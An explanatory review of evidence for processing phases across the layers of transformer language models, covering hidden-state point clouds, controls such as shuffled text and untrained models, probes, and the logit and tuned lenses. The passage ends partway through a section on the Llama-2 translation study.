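# Processing phases across the layers of transformer language models: the evidence and how phases are detected

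## Layers, hidden states and what a claim of phases says

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each text fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Most of the computation happens in a stack of layers, which share the same internal design but have different learned weights. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, GPT-2 XL has 48 and GPT-3 has 96. The design does not assign different functions to different layers, so any division of labour between them arises during training.

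Researchers have often reported that the layers of a trained model fall into a few successive phases that behave differently, but they disagree on how many. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, find three. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes a different three, in which early layers encode what a question such as "What is the capital of France?" is asking for, middle layers derive "Paris", and late layers turn the answer back into language. These groups measured different things, so the number of papers reporting a given count is weak evidence that the count is right. Evaluating any of these reports requires some knowledge of what a layer computes.

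### From tokens to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, such as GPT, Llama and Qwen. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole procedure, including training, in fewer than fifty lines of pseudocode.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. Common words such as "is" are often single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces such as "cious" or "ing". The model then looks up a learned vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position now has one vector of fixed length d, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector carried through the layers is called the residual stream, and its value at one position after layer l is the hidden state h_l.

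Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP). Attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A learned matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query vector, and two more matrices turn the stream at each position into a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, gives a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplied by one more matrix. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and sums their outputs. A causal mask sets the weight of every later position to zero so that the model cannot predict a token by looking at it. Because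 of this mask, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text, which matters when collecting hidden states.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length d. The intermediate numbers are the neurons, and there are typically 4d of them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix holds patterns to match and the second holds the vectors to add when a pattern matches.

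Most models normalise the vector before the attention and before the MLP by subtracting the mean of its coordinates, dividing by the standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and others use a simpler version without the mean subtraction. Only the normalised copy goes into the attention or the MLP, and the stream itself is unchanged. Some newer designs normalise the output of each part, which changes how large a layer's contribution can get. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) calls two of these designs standard.

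After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution. To generate longer text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and makes another pass through the layers.

### Why layers are comparable

In one line, the update at a given position is

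h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the attention output and m_l the MLP output of layer l. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out a detail that the short form hides: the MLP takes as its input h_(l−1) + a_l, the stream with the attention output already added. The Pythia models, a family that appears in many of these studies, differ on this point and compute both parts in parallel.

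The last hidden state is the initial vector plus everything that the L layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by addition. What a layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it.

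Adding a layer's output to the hidden state changes neither the number of coordinates nor what each one means. So h_3 and h_30 are points in the same d-dimensional space, and we can subtract them, measure the angle between them or multiply both by the same matrix. Not all deep networks have this property. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) points out that some shortcut connections in the original residual network for images transformed the space at regular intervals to shrink it. The best-known use of the shared space is the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to its intermediate layers. The blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and obtained next-token distributions that made intuitive sense.

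Even in a shared space, a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this representational drift and gives it as part of the reason that the same readout produces no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other model families. Lombardo and colleagues trained a separate correction for each layer. In two models of 32 billion parameters, the corrected readout ranked the model's eventual output token first about 20% of the time as early as layer 1, while the uncorrected readout detected almost nothing until the final phase. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, can also fail to transfer between layers. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), probes fitted to very early layers performed poorly on later ones. So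 when a fixed readout gives different results at two layers, the content may have changed, or only its encoding.

Comparisons between models are even weaker. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Coordinate 7 in one model therefore does not correspond to coordinate 7 in another. Comparisons between layers of the same model are still valid because all its layers rotate together.

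Some recent architectures drop the running sum. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each part of a layer takes as input a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs, so layer 30 can use layer 3's output directly. In such models, no single vector is obviously "the state after layer l", and methods that assume the plain update would need adapting.

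### Phase, boundary and relative depth

A *phase* is a run of consecutive layers that behave alike on some measure and differently from the layers before and after. A *boundary* is the layer at which an author ends one phase and begins the next. Whether layers form a phase depends on the measure, so layers 8 to 20 can form a phase in how they spread attention but not in how far they move the hidden state.

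A boundary given as a single layer number also tends to look sharper than it is in the data. Lad and colleagues warn that their boundaries are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may take different paths from the average. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), the MLP profile shifts gradually with depth in Qwen3-4B-Base and alternates in Llama 3.1-8B-Base, so a range of layers describes changes like these more accurately than a single layer.

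*Relative depth* is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 12 of 24 and layer 24 of 48 both sit at 0.5, so one axis can show models of different sizes. Some evidence supports this practice. *ShishuLM* (2025) cites comparisons between models of different sizes in which layers at similar relative depth matched best. But phases line up on this axis only if they lengthen in proportion to the model's total depth, and they may not. Across eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, Lombardo and colleagues found that each extra layer of total depth lengthened the first phase by only 0.11 layers in Qwen and 0.26 in OLMo, and the last phase by 0.00 and 0.11 respectively. The middle phase accounted for nearly all the remaining growth.

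Suppose an opening phase always lasts five layers. It would end at relative depth 0.21 in a 24-layer model and 0.10 in a 48-layer one, so a plot over relative depth would show a difference even though the phase covers the same layers in both. The choice of axis also matters for theory. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues that if networks build features level by level, models of different depth should have similar early representations at the same layer number, regardless of relative depth. A report of phases should give both the layer number and the relative depth.

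### Three claims in one sentence

The claim "a new phase begins at layer 10 of this 32-layer model" can mean that a measured curve changes shape at layer 10, that the layers on either side do different work, or that the model needs the work done in that order. Each meaning needs its own evidence, but papers can easily shift from one to another.

Supporting a claim about shape requires the curve, measured on enough text to show how noisy it is, and a comparison with a smooth alternative. People often skip the comparison, even though many detection methods return a boundary whatever the data look like. For example, Lombardo and colleagues search each half of their similarity curve for one bend, a procedure designed to give three phases. They defend it by fitting single-peaked functions to the curves, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of at least 0.9 for most models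 and 0.75 at worst. This is decent evidence that the curves rise, level off and fall, but a smooth hump does too, so the fit alone cannot show that the curve changes abruptly at the two bends.

Even a real bend in the curve is weak evidence that the layers before and after it do different work. If every layer of a model removes one fifth of the remaining distance between the current prediction and the final one, the distance drops to about a third of its starting value after five layers and to about a tenth after ten, then flattens out. A bend detector will place an elbow in this curve even though all the layers do exactly the same thing. Showing that layers do different work requires evidence about their operations, such as which positions the attention heads draw on, what kind of vectors the MLPs add, and what goes wrong when one removes a layer. The evidence is stronger when several such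 measures change at the same place. Probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, it climbs in the middle layers and later settles near 100%, which shows where a simple classifier can read off a concept but not whether later layers use it.

A claim about the order of phases is the hardest to establish, since two different kinds of work might succeed in either order. There is reason to expect that order sometimes matters, because *Talking Heads* (2024) traces cases in which early layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them. If the reading layer ran first, those features would not yet be there. Testing whether order matters requires running the layers in a different order and measuring how the output changes. The four-stage account rests partly on this approach. The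 rearrangement has to move layers across the proposed boundary, because swapping two neighbours within a phase leaves the order of phases intact. Worse output does not by itself prove that the order of phases matters, since a displaced layer receives inputs unlike any it received in training and may fail for that reason. A fairer test is to compare moves across a boundary with equally long moves within a phase and see whether the former do more damage.

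Naming a phase often adds a claim about what its layers do. Calling some layers "reasoning layers", for example, implies that they perform reasoning, even when the evidence is only a curve showing how a measurement changes across layers.

### Other things called phases

Phases across depth are stages from layer to layer in a single pass through a finished model, while phases during training are stages in how the weights change over training steps. A phase across depth can itself emerge during training. *Transformer Stages*, a set of course notes by Kowshik and Loftus (2024), summarises work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on one such phase, a run of middle layers in which hidden states spread into more dimensions. This phase is absent from untrained models. An untrained copy of a model is a useful control because it has the same architecture and number of layers, so a phase that also appears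 there cannot come from anything the model learned.

Physicists use the word more strictly. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the bulk properties of a system as some quantity, such as temperature, crosses a critical value. In theory, the change is perfectly sharp only for infinitely many particles. A stack of 32 layers has no comparable infinite limit, and in most of this literature "phase" is just a label for a run of layers. An exception is a mathematical study by Bruno and colleagues, discussed by Lombardo and colleagues, which derives three dynamical phases for an idealised transformer in the limit of very many tokens. That transformer is encoder-only and has no causal mask, so the results do not carry over directly to the language models described above.

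### Two pictures, and the order of the job

Disputes about phase boundaries reflect two views of what depth is for. In one, successive groups of layers do different jobs. In the other, which Lad and colleagues call iterative inference, each layer moves the same prediction slightly closer to its final form, and most layers resemble one another. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe something close to the second view, in which early layers favour frequent tokens as statistical guesses and later layers use context to refine them. A model could also combine the two. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports that the first and last layers rotate the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees, while the layers in between rotate it far less.

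The steps for detecting phases are the same whichever picture one starts from. The first is to record hidden states at every layer for a chosen set of texts and tokens, along with controls such as an untrained copy of the model. The second is to compute a measure at each layer, preferably several measures with different weaknesses. The third is to place boundaries by a rule fixed before seeing the measurements. The last is to test the proposed phases on other models and texts, and by removing or rearranging layers.

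## Choosing the texts, the tokens and the controls

Most geometric measures describe a set of hidden states, called a point cloud. The same layer of the same model can produce very different clouds, depending on which texts and tokens the researcher chooses. For example, shuffling the words of the input raises a measure's values for one common kind of cloud and lowers them for another.

### One point per text, or one per token

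A last-token cloud has one point per text. The researcher runs thousands of texts through the model separately and keeps only the hidden state at each text's final token, so the cloud shows how the layer arranges texts relative to one another. A within-text cloud contains the hidden states of all the tokens in a single text and shows how they spread out. With 10,000 texts, the researcher can build one last-token cloud of 10,000 points at each layer, or build 10,000 within-text clouds at each layer and average their measurements.

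Researchers usually choose the last token because, under the causal mask, only its state can depend on the whole text. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, give this reason and add that the model predicts the next token from the last token's state alone.

The last token's state may not hold all the information in the text, because later layers can still fetch information from earlier positions through attention. If a probe on last-token states stops detecting a property after layer 15, the property may still be readable at other positions. Similarly, a property that first appears at the last token in layer 10 may have been present at an earlier position since layer 4. A boundary found in last-token states can therefore mark the layer where information reaches the final position, well after the layer that computed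 it.

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that the last token is only a proxy for the whole text. They also point out that the model processes each text separately, so the points in a last-token cloud move independently. Two texts may end up close together without either having influenced the other.

Tokens in the same text influence one another, which is the main argument for studying them together. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mathematical description of transformers in which a layer's update to a token depends only on that token's state and on the distribution of all the token states in the text. A cloud of token states from one text samples that distribution. Its weakness is that it mixes states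 with very different amounts of context, since the fifth token can draw on four earlier tokens and the thousandth on 999.

Some researchers instead average the hidden states of all tokens in a text. Valeriani and colleagues did this and found semantic information forming while the cloud's dimension fell, whereas Cheng and colleagues later found it forming while the dimension rose. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the averaging partly explains this difference. The two groups also tested for semantic information in different ways, which may have contributed.

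### What happens within a text

Viswanathan and colleagues give the most detailed account of within-text clouds. They used a 10,000-document sample of the Pile, a collection of training text from 22 sources, and three 32-layer models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They kept the 2,244 documents that had at least 1,024 tokens under every model's tokeniser and cut each to its first 1,024 tokens.

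At each layer they computed three measures. Average cosine similarity is 1 when all the token vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are mostly at right angles. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe the cloud of token vectors locally. Neighbourhood overlap is the share of each token's nearest neighbours (two, in the main analysis) that remain its nearest neighbours in the next layer.

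They then repeated the measurements on shuffled text, which they made by cutting a document into 4^S equal blocks and putting the blocks in random order. With S = 1 there are four blocks of 256 tokens, so nearly every sentence stays intact. With S = 5 each block is a single token, so none of the original word order remains.

Intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers for both ordinary and shuffled text, and more shuffling produced a higher peak. In Llama, fully shuffled text had lower neighbourhood overlap than ordinary text around the peak and similar overlap elsewhere. Cosine similarity rose with depth and with shuffling.

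Shuffled text has no grammar but still produces the peak, so a within-text peak is hard to interpret as a phase of grammatical processing. Word order affects the peak's height but is not needed for the peak to appear. The evidence that the height increases gradually comes mainly from one arXiv document. The averages over all 2,244 documents compare only ordinary and fully shuffled text in Llama, though a check on 50 documents gave the same pattern in the other models.

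The study also found that the model predicted next tokens less well in texts with higher-dimensional clouds. In a further model, OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation between dimension and prediction loss was 0.69, or 0.73 when the dimension estimate used larger neighbourhoods. Viswanathan and colleagues contrast these figures with correlations of 0.51, 0.13 and −0.46 from last-token clouds. However, the last-token correlations were calculated across whole corpora, or combinations of model and corpus, and the within-text correlations across individual documents, so the difference may not be due to the type of cloud. Genre could also account for some of the within-text correlation, if repetitive documents such as code are both easy to predict and low-dimensional.

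Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling has the opposite effect in last-token clouds, where it lowers the peak. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the final states of shuffled texts share less meaning and so vary along fewer directions. Within a text, they argue, shuffling makes tokens harder to predict, and harder texts have higher-dimensional clouds. This is plausible, but the second half mostly restates the correlation they found between difficulty and dimension. Their side-by-side comparison also changes the text length along with the type of cloud. The last-token cloud comes from 20-token snippets of all 2,244 documents, and the within-text cloud comes from one document of 1,024 tokens.

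Readers who look up these results need to know which version of the paper they have, because "prompt-level" changed meaning between versions. In the January 2025 version, it refers to last-token clouds. In the later version, retitled *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, it refers to within-text clouds, and last-token clouds are called "dataset-level".

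### How many texts, how long, and how they end

The number of points matters because many measures rely on distances to nearest neighbours. With fewer points, the nearest neighbour tends to be farther away, and the measure describes the points at a coarser scale. Comparisons between datasets therefore need the same number of points from each. Gardinazzi and colleagues reduced each of their four datasets to its first 8,000 texts for this reason, and checked how their results changed with subsets of 100 to 1,000.

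A within-text cloud has one point per token, so Viswanathan and colleagues cut every document to 1,024 tokens. This excluded shorter documents, which made up 78% of their sample, so their findings describe long documents and may not hold for short prompts.

Studies that use last-token clouds must also choose a sequence length. Cheng and colleagues used sequences of 20 tokens, counted in the corpus text rather than by each model's tokeniser, so the number of model tokens can differ between models. They repeated the experiments on the Pile with 128-token sequences for Pythia and OPT and obtained very similar results. This suggests that the findings are robust to length for short passages, but it provides little evidence about documents of several thousand tokens.

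The final token also affects the shape of the cloud, especially in early layers. Before the first layer, the states contain no context, so two texts of equal length that end in "the" start at the same point even if all their other words differ. In the first few layers, texts may be neighbours mainly because they end in the same token.

One remedy is to use texts that all end in the same token. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares identical and non-identical tokens in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. For identical tokens, early-layer states varied with context, and states close together increasingly led to similar predictions as depth increased. This link between distance and prediction broke down for non-identical tokens. A claim that late layers arrange states by what they predict could therefore hold for one sample and fail for the other.

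One advantage of cutting texts at arbitrary points, as Cheng and colleagues did, is that ordinary and shuffled sequences end in roughly the same mix of tokens. If the ordinary texts all stopped at the end of a sentence, most would end in a full stop and most of the shuffled ones would not, so a difference between the two clouds might reflect only punctuation.

The source of the texts can also affect comparisons between models. Viswanathan and colleagues found that Pythia, the only one of their three models known to have trained on the Pile, had a lower dimension peak and higher neighbourhood overlap than the other two. Ordinary text also has a lower peak and higher overlap than shuffled text. Pythia's training on the documents might explain its results, although the difference in peak height was small and the models differ in other ways.

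### Where to read the state, and what to do with the first token

Cheng et al. and Viswanathan et al. read the residual stream after each layer's attention and MLP, using the hidden states that the Hugging Face Transformers library returns. Gardinazzi et al. instead read the last token at each normalisation step.

Taking hidden states before or after normalisation changes the distances between them. For example, two states that point in the same direction but have lengths 10 and 20 are 10 units apart in the residual stream, but they become identical if normalisation rescales every vector to the same length. Each normalisation step also multiplies the coordinates by its own learned scale, which weakens the shared coordinate system that makes layers comparable. States from before normalisation are therefore better for comparing layers directly, while normalised states show what the attention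 or MLP receives as input.

In many Hugging Face models, including Llama, the last hidden state returned has already passed through the final normalisation, while the earlier ones have not. This mismatch alone may cause a jump at the last layer, which can be mistaken for a phase boundary.

Whether to include the first token is a separate decision. The first token cannot attend to any other token, so its state is the same in every text that begins with it, and some tokenisers add the same start marker to every text. Massive activations, which are coordinates far larger than the rest, also typically occur at the first token. Last-token clouds exclude it. In a within-text cloud of 1,024 points, it barely affects an average over nearest neighbours but can dominate a measure of total variance. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the first 1,024 tokens of each document, so their clouds probably included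 it. Computing each measure with and without the first token shows whether it changes the result.

### What each control can rule out

Shuffling the words of a text keeps the frequency of every word but destroys syntax and most of the meaning. If a phase looks the same on shuffled text, neither syntax nor coherent meaning is necessary to produce it. If the phase weakens or disappears, the cause is less clear, because shuffled text is also unlike the training data and nearly impossible to predict. The change might come from the loss of syntax or from a general response to strange input.

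The shuffling method also matters. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffle tokens within each document, so a shuffled article about chemistry keeps its chemistry vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues shuffle an entire corpus before cutting it into sequences, which also removes the topic. Loss of topic could therefore explain a difference between ordinary and shuffled text only when the whole corpus is shuffled.

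Partial corruption is more informative than a single shuffled version. If shuffling blocks of 256 tokens hardly changes a measure but shuffling blocks of four changes it sharply, the measure depends on structure longer than a few tokens and shorter than a few hundred. Viswanathan and colleagues also replaced a growing fraction of the words in WikiText sentences with random words. The within-text dimension profiles changed with the fraction replaced, which shows that the measure is sensitive to wrong words as well as wrong order.

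Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, shows which phases come from the architecture or the input alone. A phase that appears only after training depends on something the model learned, though the comparison does not show what. It is better to test several untrained copies, since their random weights differ.

A control described as "untrained" may have had some training. Cheng and colleagues report that their dimension peak is absent from untrained models, but the evidence appears to come from training checkpoints of Pythia, and the earliest checkpoint in their list of settings is from step 512 of 143,000. Viswanathan and colleagues compared an untrained Pythia with the trained one on 50 documents and also found that the peak develops with training.

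Researchers can check whether a bump in the curve is due to chance in the choice of texts by repeating the measurement on several subsamples. Cheng and colleagues split 50,000 sequences from each corpus into five sets of 10,000, and Gardinazzi and colleagues used 16 subsets of 500 texts. If the subsets agree, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, but they could still share a bias, such as every text being too short.

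The shaded bands in the resulting plots show different things in different papers. Gardinazzi and colleagues show the standard deviation across their 16 subsets. If the subsets are independent, the standard error of the mean is a quarter of that. Viswanathan and colleagues' bands show how much individual documents differ, which is far more than the uncertainty of the mean over 2,244 documents. Some of Cheng and colleagues' bands combine variation between subsets with variation between corpora. None of these bands directly gives the uncertainty of a phase boundary. To estimate that, one can locate the boundary separately in each subset and report the range of layers where it falls.

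### Checklist for a reproducible report

- The exact model and checkpoint, and the numbering of layers, including whether layer 0 is the embedding.
- The corpus, the rules for selecting texts, and whether any of the models trained on it.
- The number of texts, their length in model tokens, and where they were cut.
- Whether each cloud contains last tokens, all tokens of one text or averages, and how many points it has.
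- Which tokens the texts end in, and whether the first token and any start marker are included.
- The exact point where the state was read, and any normalisation, especially at the last layer.
- How the shuffled text was made, how the untrained weights were obtained, and any measurement setting that differs between the controls and the main experiment.
- The number of subsamples, whether they overlap, and what the error bars represent.

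## Reading out what each layer holds

The most direct way to characterise a layer is to read something out of its hidden states. A probe tests for one property the researcher has chosen, such as whether a word is a noun. A lens converts the hidden state into a next-token distribution, as though the model ended at that layer. Both methods produce a curve over depth that researchers can examine for phases. The curve depends on the readout as well as the model, so changing the readout can move or remove a phase boundary.

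### How to probe a layer

Suppose the property is part of speech. The researcher runs sentences with known tags through the model, with its weights fixed, and saves each word's hidden state at each layer. For each layer, they train a small classifier to predict the tag from the hidden state, then measure its accuracy on new sentences.

These accuracies need a baseline, because the word alone is often enough to predict the label. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports that probes got 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, before any layer had run. If such a probe reached 95% at layer 5, the first five layers would account for only six points of that. A classifier can also learn a task from its training labels even if the model never learned it. Keeping the classifier small reduces this risk, and running the same probe on an untrained copy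 of the model shows how much of it remains.

### From part of speech to coreference

BERT is a transformer without a causal mask, trained to fill in hidden words. Older language software usually worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the grammar, then worked out who did what to whom. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence.

The study used eight tasks. Three concern grammar: parts of speech, phrases (constituents) and grammatical links between words (dependencies). The other five cover named entity types, semantic roles (who did what to whom), proto-roles (finer properties of those roles), relations between entities, and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). For coreference, the probe might receive only the hidden states of "the doctor" and "she", so any information about the surrounding words has to come through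 BERT's attention.

Their first measure lets the probe draw on all layers at once. Its input is a weighted sum of a word's hidden states, with positive weights s_l that add up to one, and training adjusts these weights along with the probe. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under the weights:

centre of gravity = Σ l · s_l

The second measure uses a series of probes. One has access to layer 0 alone, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. Let Δ_l be the improvement in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, when layer l becomes available. Then

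expected layer = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

with both sums starting at layer 1. If F1 rises by six points with layer 1, by two with layer 2 and not at all afterwards, the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×2)/8 = 1.25.

On the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures put part of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base gave the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth.

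The averages don't show how much the tasks overlap across layers. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were almost uniform across layers. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have a centre of gravity of 12, so a value near the middle can mean either that the middle layers matter most or that no layer stands out. The two measures also give different locations. For many tasks, F1 improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues.

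Individual sentences often departed from the average order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to "organisation", meaning the sports team, only after the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the result and found the evidence for a pipeline-like separation of layers inconclusive. They found stronger regularities with their own probing method, which also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, than with layer depth alone. The ordering of the averages still holds as a measurement on two BERT models, but their criticism leaves the division of BERT into tagging, parsing and meaning phases unsupported. The overlap in the original numbers was already a reason to doubt that division.

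Even perfectly separated probe curves don't show whether the model uses the properties being probed. For example, a direction in the residual stream might distinguish nouns from verbs even though no later weight matrix responds to it. A probe could reach 100% accuracy on that direction, yet deleting it would leave the output unchanged. Testing for use requires changing the property in the hidden state, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes accordingly. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent either, since it may be at another token's position or in a form that a small classifier cannot decode.

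### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens needs no property chosen in advance, because its output covers the whole vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U to an intermediate state:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

The logit lens in effect treats the later layers as adding nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* identifies two problems with this. If the later layers add much the same vector whatever the text, the lens omits a constant that the final readout depends on. If they change how the state encodes its content, the unembedding computes its scores from the wrong directions.

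The logit lens works worst on early layers because it leaves out more of the computation there. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The lens was also systematically biased toward some tokens. One can measure this bias by averaging the lens's distribution over many positions and computing its KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) from the final layer's average. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits.

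The tuned lens adds a learned matrix and a learned vector for each layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l replaces the missing constant, and the matrix A_l corrects for the change of encoding. Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. The target is the model's own output rather than the true next word, so learning facts that the model lacks would not reduce the lens's training loss. The lens was far less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions fitted real text better in every model family the paper compared.

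But the same training target rewards the use of anything in the hidden state that correlates with the final output, whether or not the model has computed that output yet.

### One layer under two lenses

Suppose a model's hidden state has three coordinates and its vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome". The unembedding uses the first coordinate as the score for Paris and the second as the score for Rome, and it doesn't use the third. At layer 10, the first two coordinates are zero. The third is 2 if the next token should be Paris and −2 if it should be Rome.

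Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens at layer 10 gives each token a probability of 0.5 on every text, so the layer appears to hold no information about the next token. A tuned lens can learn to copy the third coordinate into the first and its negative into the second. For a Paris text, the scores then become 2 and −2, and the probability of Paris is 0.98. If layer 20 of the model performs the same copy, the logit-lens probability of Paris jumps from 0.5 to 0.98 at that layer, while the tuned-lens probability stays at 0.98 from layer 10 onwards.

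Both curves are valid. The jump marks the layer where the answer takes the form that the final readout uses, possibly long after the model has computed it. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state was to one that yields the answer directly. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, from five model families, on inferring how people in short stories are related. In one story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the missing last word is Elizabeth's relationship to Michael. In every model, the logit lens began to assign very high probability to words for relatives around two-thirds of the way through the layers. In almost all of them, that probability dipped again in the final layers.

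This dip may be partly an effect of the prompts. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the ten-step stories reached 50% at intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank. Curth and colleagues suspect that this happened because they prompted the model without its chat format.

### Early guesses, or a default of the lens?

The tuned lens and the logit lens also give opposite results for the early layers of real models. Gupta and colleagues ran the tuned lens on Wikipedia text in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. At Pythia's first layer, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. Roughly 80% of those early predictions changed by the final layer. Under the logit lens, most top predictions in early layers were rare tokens, outside the thousand most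 frequent.

Gupta and colleagues rely on the tuned lens for their claim that later layers refine early guesses. But a layer with no information about the next token would look much the same through the lens. The best the lens could then do is output the average next-token distribution, in which frequent tokens rank highest, so the early guesses could come from the lens rather than the layer.

They ran two checks for bias in the lens. In the first, the average probability that the lens assigned to each token matched the final layer's average, but a well-fitted lens on an uninformative layer would also pass this test. In the second, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This is better evidence, because a lens that could set each token's score separately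 would have largely stopped predicting "the". But the tuned lens can only move the hidden state as a whole, and moving it towards other frequent words may also raise the score of "the".

The same default complicates a finding about parts of speech. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that token first reached the top rank at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. But if the lens outputs "the" by default, every final prediction of "the" will appear to be settled early, even if the early layers have extracted nothing from the text.

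Factual answers are less exposed to this problem because names are rarely among the most frequent tokens. For correct three-token answers in Pythia, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. This order makes sense because later tokens can be easier to predict, as "City" is after "New York". The depth at which a token becomes the top prediction therefore varies by about fifteen layers within a single name, and a phase boundary computed from an average over tokens blends these cases.

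Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment without a lens. They gave the model a multiple-choice question with the answers A to D and, at one layer, replaced the hidden state at the final position with the corresponding state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they made the replacement in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they made it in a later one. This suggests that after an early replacement, the remaining layers can still recover the set of valid answers from the rest of the prompt, and that after a later one they no longer do. The result is causal evidence of a change at the final position, though only for questions with a fixed set of answers.

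They also used the replacement experiment to check the lens, defining the lens-based transition as the first layer at which the valid answers fill the top ranks. This transition matched the experiment's result in three models but came too late in Llama3-8B. There, the lens kept ranking "neutral", which was not an option, among the top candidates for the sentiment task, and it sometimes ranked a lower-case letter in place of a valid one, which delayed the transition.

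### English on the way to Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known phases found with the logit lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They studied the three sizes of Llama-2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers and were trained on data that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English so they could read off the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at each layer.

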